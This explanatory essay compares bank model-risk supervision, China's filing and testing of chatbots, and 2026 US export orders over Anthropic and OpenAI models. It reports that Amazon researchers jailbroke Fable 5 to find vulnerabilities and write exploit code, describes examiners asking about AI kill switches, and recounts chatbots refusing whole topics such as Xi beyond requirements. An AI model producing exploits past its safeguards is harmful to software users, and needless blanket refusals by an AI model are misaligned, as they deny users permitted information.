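On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance (numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve) on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The agencies advised banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test each one, and monitor results afterwards. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

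SR 11-7 was never legally binding, but examiners had no other standard for judging models, so a bank that fell short of it could expect an MRA. Large banks hired whole departments to validate models and keep records for the next examination. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017 for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. In 2021, all three agencies issued rules confirming that guidance does not bind banks, and a joint statement that year (SR 21-8) repeated the point for models that detect money laundering. These clarifications suggest that banks had been treating guidance as binding.

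SR 11-7 covered machine learning without any change to its text. The guidance defined a model broadly, as a method that uses statistical or similar techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates, and machine-learning credit scoring fits that definition. When the agencies asked for public comment on banks' use of AI in March 2021, they listed the model-risk guidance among the existing texts that applied. But under SR 11-7, validators were expected to examine a model's theory and design, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the model gives a particular applicant a low score. The guidance also depended on models changing slowly enough for validators to keep up.

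The agencies replaced SR 11-7 and SR 21-8 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps the core ideas of independent challenge, validation and monitoring. The agencies accept that measuring interpretability or comparing a model with others may be more practical than studying its theory. The definition of a model covers only "complex" methods, and the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care.

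Two other changes matter more for AI. SR 26-2 states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it, although a footnote says supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It also excludes generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. Other AI models, including the invented bank's lending model, are still covered. For the excluded systems, the guidance tells banks to choose the right controls based on their own risk management practices.

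### What examiners were asking about AI

Examiners began asking about those systems without waiting for new guidance. In June 2026, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. The agencies wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

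Examiners also asked whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond what the bank had authorized, who had the power to intervene, and whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut the system down. They wanted to know how the bank made sure that its AI vendors and their subcontractors met the standards the bank itself had to meet, and what it would do if a vendor's system was breached.

The sources said that the agencies were gathering information, partly in writing and partly in conversation, and were not yet prescribing anything. A bank may still treat a question as an instruction. A compliance officer who has to tell examiners that the bank has no kill switch will probably want one before they return. The bank may then ask for one in its contract with an AI developer, who can't see what the examiners asked.

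The agencies were relying partly on model-risk principles, according to the same report, even though SR 26-2 had just excluded generative and agentic AI. Bankers therefore had to work out from the conversation which principles still applied. PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* quoted a May 1 speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked whether the agencies had set reasonable expectations and whether bankers were comfortable discussing new technology with examiners. The agencies had announced in April that they would formally ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

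### Whether the attention makes banks safer

Agencies give more attention to banks they already worry about, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. To avoid this problem, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that a bank of a given size may be one of the largest in one Federal Reserve district but not in another. Using records of how supervisors spent their time, they found that the largest banks in a district got more attention even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones in other districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

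This is good evidence that supervision works on average, because a bank's rank in its district depends on its neighbours as well as its own condition. But it measures hours of attention, so it cannot show which of the examiners' demands were useful. An average over mostly ordinary banks also cannot establish whether examiners would catch a very unusual one.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was very unusual. It quadrupled in size within a few years, and by the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its regulatory capital, so its capital ratios looked healthy. Tarullo notes that its reported equity of $15 billion would have been about minus $3 billion at market prices. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced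 a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, SVB's examiners had 31 open findings on safety and soundness when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Officials had spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding that they never delivered. When SVB's internal models gave unfavourable results on liquidity and interest rates, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and its examiners did not respond quickly or forcefully. They also focused on how the bank managed liquidity risk and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had.

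Examiners' findings on SVB accumulated but changed little, and they often missed the most important problems. We can't judge from one failure how often supervision succeeds, because nobody writes reports on banks that don't fail. Hindsight also makes decisions look worse. Tarullo makes both points but still thinks such failures will recur, because SVB's supervision resembled what went wrong before the 2008 crisis.

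Tarullo argues that supervision is needed because banks find ways around capital rules. The rules cannot limit a bank's risk of failure directly, because nobody can measure it, so they limit proxies for it. When an early international rule required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, banks wrote many lines that lasted just under a year. An examiner inside the bank has to notice such workarounds and decide whether they defeat the rule's purpose. This takes judgement, which Tarullo thinks the agencies' own management discourages.

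Senior officials can't watch every examination, so they issue priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe even if something else goes wrong. An examiner who neglects it to pursue an unlisted worry risks a rebuff from superiors, and the bank may then take that examiner less seriously. Any particular bank's failure is unlikely and distant, while the damage to the examiner's career would be immediate. When leaders say nothing about a subject, examiners spend a lot of time guessing what they want, and banks are left to guess what the examiners want.

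The same incentives can produce too much supervision or too little. Examiners may issue MRAs on minor points to show they have covered the list, or insist on one "best practice" when the bank's own method works as well. This account explains how SVB could have so many findings and so little correction, which makes it more convincing than the view that examiners are simply too harsh or too soft. It is weakest in its evidence on motives, which comes partly from Tarullo's informal conversations with supervisors.

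Tarullo doubts that small reforms would be enough and suggests that AI may be the best hope. The agencies would train a model on financial data and confidential examination records to flag unusual risks. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and record their response, which would make it safer for them to raise an unlisted problem and harder to ignore one. Tarullo calls this speculative. A model trained on past examinations could also miss the same kinds of risks those examinations missed.

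### Narrowing what examiners may cite

The banking agencies' current leaders have limited what examiners can demand. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve told its staff to focus on material financial risks, and Bowman argued in Fortune (2025) that this would strengthen the banking system and make supervision fairer and more transparent. Guynn and Williams expanded these instructions in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) followed in September. A separate rule of April 7, 2026 bars regulators from using reputation risk, according to an agency release reposted by Mondo Visione (2026).

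The OCC and the FDIC set their limits in a notice-and-comment rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). They issued it on August 27, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

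| | OCC and FDIC rule | Federal Reserve memo of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies an MRA on safety and soundness | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | A significant probability of significant financial harm |
| Risk that justifies enforcement against an unsafe practice | Material harm is likely | An "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm |
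| Smaller concerns | A nonbinding observation | A nonbinding observation |
| Numerical tests | None | Two losses that clearly count as significant, with more tests planned |

Under the rule, examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law or for harm that has already happened. But they would have trouble issuing one to the invented bank for its untested lending model, because they would have to argue that the lapse could foreseeably do material damage to the bank's finances. If car loans were a small part of its business, they would probably fail. The bank would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if its model discriminated against some applicants, but the OCC and the FDIC do not issue MRAs under federal consumer finance laws to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for enforcing those laws at banks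 of that size, and Fortune described it in November 2025 as effectively not operating.

The examiners could still make an observation. The bank would not have to act on it or show it to the board, and the examiners could not turn it into an MRA merely because the bank had ignored it for years. But they could use the same facts to support a lower rating, so a bank that cares about its rating would still have a reason to act on the observation.

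Supporters of the rule argue that examiners had used MRAs to make policy one bank at a time, in private, when they should have proposed public rules. American Action Forum describes MRAs as informal communications that often act as de facto mandates. Supporters also complain that a large share of findings concerned paperwork and procedures, which took up bank employees' time. A bank can cite a published threshold when it argues with an examiner or appeals. Tarullo, who opposes the reforms overall, agrees that examiners have sometimes overreached in this way.

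Opponents replied that weak procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, and that examiners who must wait for foreseeable material harm may act too late. The OCC and FDIC answered that this did not match their supervisory experience. Critics can't check this claim, because that experience is mostly confidential. The agencies also argued that the new test would have allowed an MRA at SVB, because a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. This is plausible, but SVB's examiners already had the power to act and were slow to use it. Tarullo reads the inspector general's report as suggesting that leaders had made formal action harder to start. If so, a higher threshold would add to the problem.

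The OCC expects the rule to save its 986 banks a combined total of more than $100 million a year, mostly in staff time and consultants' fees. The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. On these two figures alone, the rule's expected costs would exceed its savings if it raised the yearly chance of another such failure by more than half a percentage point ($100 million / $20 billion). The real threshold could be higher, because the OCC's figure is a minimum and leaves out banks that the FDIC supervises. It could also be lower, because a large failure hurts other banks and their borrowers. The OCC considers delays in spotting risks unlikely, but concedes that the net effect will depend on its own policies and on how bank managers respond.

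A few commenters wanted the rule to define "material" by a fixed sum or percentage, but the agencies refused because they wanted examiners to judge materiality from the facts of each case. They also decided that the threshold should fall as a bank's size and complexity rise, without saying by how much. In Kaplow's terms, the agencies have published an open norm, and each bank will learn in confidence from its own examiners what it means.

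The Federal Reserve's version is easier to reverse because it is a memo. A future vice chair could replace it with another memo, while the OCC and the FDIC would have to propose a new rule and take comments again. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) found that the April changes favoured banks on balance and noted that the Federal Reserve could make them without rulemaking. The memo invites banks to report examiners who break its principles and lets the vice chair grant exceptions to its thresholds.

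## How generative AI services get registered in China

A Chinese developer usually has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices before the public can use its chatbot. In this process, called filing, officials assess the service and add it to a public list. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the CAC's November 20 announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figure was 439 in June 2025.

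For chatbots, Chinese officials began testing the model first and accepting the provider's filing only once they were satisfied. The written rules make filing look like a notice to the government. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms under 2022 rules written for recommendation systems. Those older rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch.

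Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, described this practice in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drawing on official documents and conversations with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Two scholars had interpreted the system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan described something closer to licensing. Sheehan's interpretation fits public chatbots better, because officials get access to the model before launch and can keep it offline.

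### Full filing or registration

Providers must file if their service has "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilization", which in practice covers nearly any generative product open to the public. Companies generally don't have to file for tools used only by their own employees, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had sometimes required filings for products meant only for business customers.

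According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), the procedure a company must follow depends on who controls the model. The guide was written for AppInChina, which sells filing help to foreign companies. A company needs a full filing if it trains its own model, changes the weights of someone else's, or runs an open-source model itself. If its app only calls a model that has already completed filing, the company can instead register with its local CAC office, which is a lighter procedure. An app remains eligible for registration if the company writes new prompts, but usually not if it fine-tunes the model. An app that searches a set of documents before answering often qualifies, but this depends on its design and on the local office.

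An app that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot register. Sabio advises most foreign companies to operate through a Chinese entity and build on a filed Chinese model. Many Chinese companies are also unsure of their regulatory status. Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies adding a large model to their business often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight away.

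*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generative product needs both the older algorithm filing with the central CAC and the newer generative AI filing with the provincial office. Bit Wise's sources considered the algorithm filing largely a formality and the generative AI filing much harder.

### From the first conversation to a filing number

A hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou has fine-tuned an open-source model to help students with homework, so it needs a full filing. It starts with the CAC's Zhejiang office and would be wise to talk to officials there before submitting anything. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions describes this informal consultation as universal, although no regulation requires it. Officials explain which documents they want, point out likely problems and give a rough timetable. Sabio says companies ask the provincial office for its current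 requirements because no public national checklist covers every province, though firms that sell advice may exaggerate how necessary such contact is.

The start-up then assembles its documents, including a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The first detailed instructions for the assessment came from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, required an in-house report to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment. One person could sign in two of these roles, with a note explaining why.

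Next, the start-up gives officials test accounts so that they can question the model. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, others that these offices only forward the documents to Beijing, and some lawyers said that the CAC had hired outside agencies. Officials may also visit. An employee of a real Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in July 2024 that a special CAC team had done the audit in its conference room, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, which quotes the article.

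If officials dislike the model's answers, the start-up adjusts the model and tries again. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always resubmit, but some companies may repeat this process for a long time. Sabio reports that delays often occur because the product does not match the paperwork, for instance when the assessment describes a safeguard that doesn't work in the test account.

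After officials accept a filing, the provincial office publishes it and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The developer must display the model's name and filing number in its product. A product can have a filing without being on sale. In July 2026, the CAC listed Apple Intelligence and six other phone services. An industry source quoted in *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) said the companies had not necessarily opened the features to users.

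The list has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions gives the 2024 totals. The February figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the June figures come from Sabio.

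| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals count only successful filings, so nobody outside the CAC can work out a pass rate. In May 2024, the news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% had completed filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public. The SEC's published letters have a similar bias, but they describe each firm's plan, while an entry in the Chinese list identifies a service without explaining what its developer had to change.

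Filing also leaves some uncertainty about updates. Developers must repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates, a term the technical documents do not define. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates probably do not appear in the public record. This avoids the queue that made Upstart give up its no-action letter, but the public can learn little from a filing number about the version now in use.

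### The published test

TC260 released TC260-003 on February 29, 2024. In May it issued a draft national standard based on that document, with comments open until July 22, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

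The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion and harming the national image to promoting violence or obscenity. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to uses such as medical information and psychological counselling. Developers must build sets of test questions and check samples of the model's responses.

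| Test material | Minimum size | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | – | Updated at least weekly |

A model should answer some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so on paper a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse everything about politics. Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

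GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so Chinese law does not oblige companies to follow it. The 90% requirement is in its main text, but the refusal thresholds and question-set sizes are in an appendix "for reference". But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing work, and Sabio treats it as the current technical baseline. Developers therefore have much the same reason to follow it as American banks had to follow SR 11-7, because the officials who use the text also decide whether to accept the filing. TC260-003 did allow a developer to report that it had not met a provision and prove that another measure worked equally well.

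Some requirements changed between TC260-003 and the national standard. TC260-003 required companies building on another company's foundation model to use one that had completed filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some lawyers thought that enough fine-tuning would solve the problem. Bit Wise noted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause. The draft also dropped a general warning about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, and the final list of 31 risks contains no equivalent. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspending a user after three improper inputs in a row or five in a day, but under the final standard each developer sets the number and announces it.

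A model's score depends heavily on who writes the questions. Developers write their own for the assessment, and the standard does not require them to try to trick the model. ByteDance's chatbot scored highest on a Fudan University laboratory's harder questions about socialist values, with a compliance rate of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. ByteDance's model had already completed filing. The tests differ, so its 66.4% does not mean it should have failed the assessment, but a developer that scores 90% on its own questions cannot assume it will do as well on the CAC's.

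### What companies learn only from officials

The Hangzhou company failed its first review. Its employee told the Financial Times that the reason "wasn't very clear", so staff asked people at other AI companies for help. It passed on its second attempt, after several months. This is one unnamed person's account, but Bit Wise's lawyers also described procedures that varied between companies and changed within a few months.

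NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the published minimums. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase profits when developers think filing is difficult, but it also has relevant experience, and one of its subsidiaries helped draft the national standard.

The 97% figure could be a sensible safety margin. If a model refuses exactly 95% of the questions it should refuse, a random sample of 300 will contain the 285 refusals needed to pass only about 57% of the time. At a true rate of 97%, the chance rises to about 98%. A developer that wants to pass on the first attempt would therefore aim for 97% even if every official applied the published threshold exactly.

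Some reported question sets are too large to be explained by a margin of this kind. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) reproduces the passage. The first range is 10 to 35 times the written minimum. The Journal did not name its sources. Its numbers are far above NetEase's, perhaps because the sources dealt with different offices or with larger developers. A new developer cannot tell which figure applies to its own filing.

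Developers also have to infer what officials care about most. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control would be the priority, although nobody has published the CAC's own test. The written standard supports this view, because it requires more questions for each political or discrimination risk than for other risks. How strictly officials apply these priorities may change over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders tighten ideological control when they feel strong and favour growth when they do not.

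Registration may differ by region, but the differences are hard to measure. Beijing accounted for 30% of filed models in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Beijing's office sees far more cases than most others and has probably settled more questions. Waiting times are just as hard to determine. Tech Jack Solutions gives ten working days for the initial review, but Sabio warns that a full filing can take several months and that no national time limit exists.

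Sensitive dates could plausibly affect registration too, but the evidence is about chatbots refusing to discuss them. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots refused questions about June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A developer could use weekly keyword updates to prepare for an anniversary, but Bit Wise's lawyers did not describe officials asking for extra measures or delaying filings around one.

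### Filters, refusals and hired help

Evidence from named sources is strongest on how developers control answers. Huan Li, who created the chatbot Chatie.IO, explained in Lider's *China creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024) that programmers find it very hard to control the text a language model writes. They therefore add a second model, similar to a spam filter, that sorts each answer into categories and replaces it if the category is sensitive. The Financial Times saw this happen when an answer from the chatbot Yi disappeared and an apology took its place. An unnamed Beijing start-up quoted in Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* said its model had almost no restrictions of its own, so the company put a lot of effort into filtering.

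Some developers block whole subjects. Moonshot's Kimi refused all questions about Xi, according to Asia Business Daily. Eulerpool reports that an unnamed developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to answer such questions during testing, but that nobody monitors them once they are live. If so, the 5% limit on refusals affects the version officials test more than the one the public uses.

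That account probably no longer describes enforcement accurately. Bit Wise found signs of continuing contact between the CAC and developers after launch. In 2026 the CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). But the targets Sabio lists include missing filings, weak content filters and poor labelling, not excessive refusal, so developers still have little reason to fear blocking too much.

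Developers also hire people who know the process. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* recounts a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a "cottage industry" of agencies that coach companies for the test. This appears to be a change from 2024, when industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody paid outsiders to run the safety assessment, although coaching a company and testing its model are different services. An agent who has handled 50 filings has seen dozens of rejections and revisions that the CAC never publishes. American securities lawyers can learn what passes by comparing published letters, but a Chinese start-up has to buy this knowledge or get it from friends.

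Companies could also falsify their registration paperwork. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that they could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. This is one person's opinion about what is possible, but several lawyers also told Bit Wise that rules on the origin of training data are hard to enforce. In April 2024, Alibaba openly asked for looser limits on training data and suggested controlling what models produce instead.

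### Flexible rules or excessive caution

Defenders of China's approach argue that it lets rules keep up with technology. Lawyers writing in Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* say that separate measures for each technology help regulators respond faster than a single AI law would. The history of filing partly supports this. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering fully reviewing only high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to reduce companies' compliance costs. Registration, which spares apps on filed models a full review, has since grown about ninefold.

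Officials also published some of what they learned. According to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, Beijing worked with AI companies on the rules it formalized in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. These companies could explain what was practical and learn early what officials wanted. A start-up outside the drafting group had to rely on the public comment period and its own filing.

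The opposing view is that vague demands make developers block too much and depend on officials' goodwill. Testing this requires separating excessive blocking from the censorship that officials intend. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre is probably what the CAC wants. One developer's chatbot refused to discuss Xi at all, which probably went further than the CAC required, because ByteDance's Doubao, under the same regulator, gave the Financial Times a long list of Xi's achievements and remained in service.

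Vagueness is only part of the explanation. Let p be the chance that an answer on some topic gets the developer into trouble, C the cost of that trouble and b the benefit of answering. Blocking the topic pays when

p × C > b

Suppose, using invented figures, that an answer is worth 0.01 yuan to the developer and a serious offence costs 1 million yuan in delays and repairs. Blocking is then more profitable than answering if more than one answer in 100 million causes such an offence. Clearer instructions would lower that risk, but no developer can make a language model that reliable. To make answering worthwhile, the CAC would also have to reduce the penalty for an honest mistake or start penalizing needless refusals after launch as it does in the test.

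Caution may also be increasing. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's updated R1 model was more guarded on sensitive topics than the original. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek received an instruction or guessed at one. The effects also reach users abroad. In a test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots accessed through accounts located in New York all kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives.

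The case for flexibility is strongest on procedure, where the CAC has created a lighter route and published a detailed standard. It is much weaker on political content, because developers still learn the limits from regulators' private reactions to their models. The 133 filings in two months suggest that uncertainty does not deter most determined companies, although the count leaves out those that gave up or never applied. The CAC could reduce the guesswork by publishing anonymized summaries of why it sent models back. It might hesitate to do this for political questions, since a precise account of what a chatbot may not discuss would draw attention to those subjects.

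## Orders and requests about single models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, American developers did not have to register a chatbot or pass a government test before launching it. An executive order of June 2 had called for voluntary pre-release review. Even so, officials kept three new models from most of their intended users that month. Anthropic received a binding order about two models it had just released, and OpenAI received a request about one it was about to release.

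### How an "is informed" letter works

US export rules rely mostly on published lists of goods, software and technology that firms need a licence to send to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify a single firm, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Under the regulation that Commerce cited to Anthropic, BIS can send such a letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or one of several other countries. BIS reviews any licence application with a presumption of denial, so the firm should expect a refusal.

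The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish these letters, although they often precede wider public restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that it can send a letter without the formal agreement of State, Defense and Energy, the three other departments that have a say in ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

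Before 2026, the AI industry knew these letters mainly from the chip trade. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that, according to the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer, BIS was sending more of them and some recipients thought them unfair because their competitors did not always get one. The letters had usually named particular customers, but in May 2025 BIS told three makers of chip design software that they needed a licence to supply any Chinese company. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this a novel use of the tool. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) reported that two of the three disclosed their letters themselves. BIS withdrew the requirements on July 2, less than six weeks after imposing them.

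### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

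Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Its researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

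On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" it did not describe. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In Axios' chronology, the 90-minute deadline came by phone, so Anthropic faced an informal expectation without a binding order for more than four hours. Later summaries often attribute the deadline to the letter.

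In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

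The government and Anthropic disagree about how avoidable this was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have wanted the model taken down before debating the technical case, while Anthropic wanted that debate first.

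After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), to more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained off the market. A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

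News reports connected the return to a new filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the company had trained one with the government's help. The filter stops nearly all attempts to use the reported technique, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. It is less clear whether the filter was a formal condition. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter's commitments do not include the filter. The government probably expected it before ending the order, but another developer could not learn that from the letter.

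It also could not learn what standard the original safeguards had failed. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

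### The request about GPT-5.6

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before Anthropic's shutdown. On June 24, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

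The request had no legal force, and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But the request came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* quoted a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Kessler was blunt about the connection in July, telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Unlike Parrillo's carmakers, who obey because they need a certificate, OpenAI needed none, but it had just seen the government create a licence requirement for a competitor in an afternoon.

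The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. By July 8, OpenAI was expanding the preview to users abroad, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. The public launch followed on July 9.

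| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | "Is informed" letter | Request from two White House offices |
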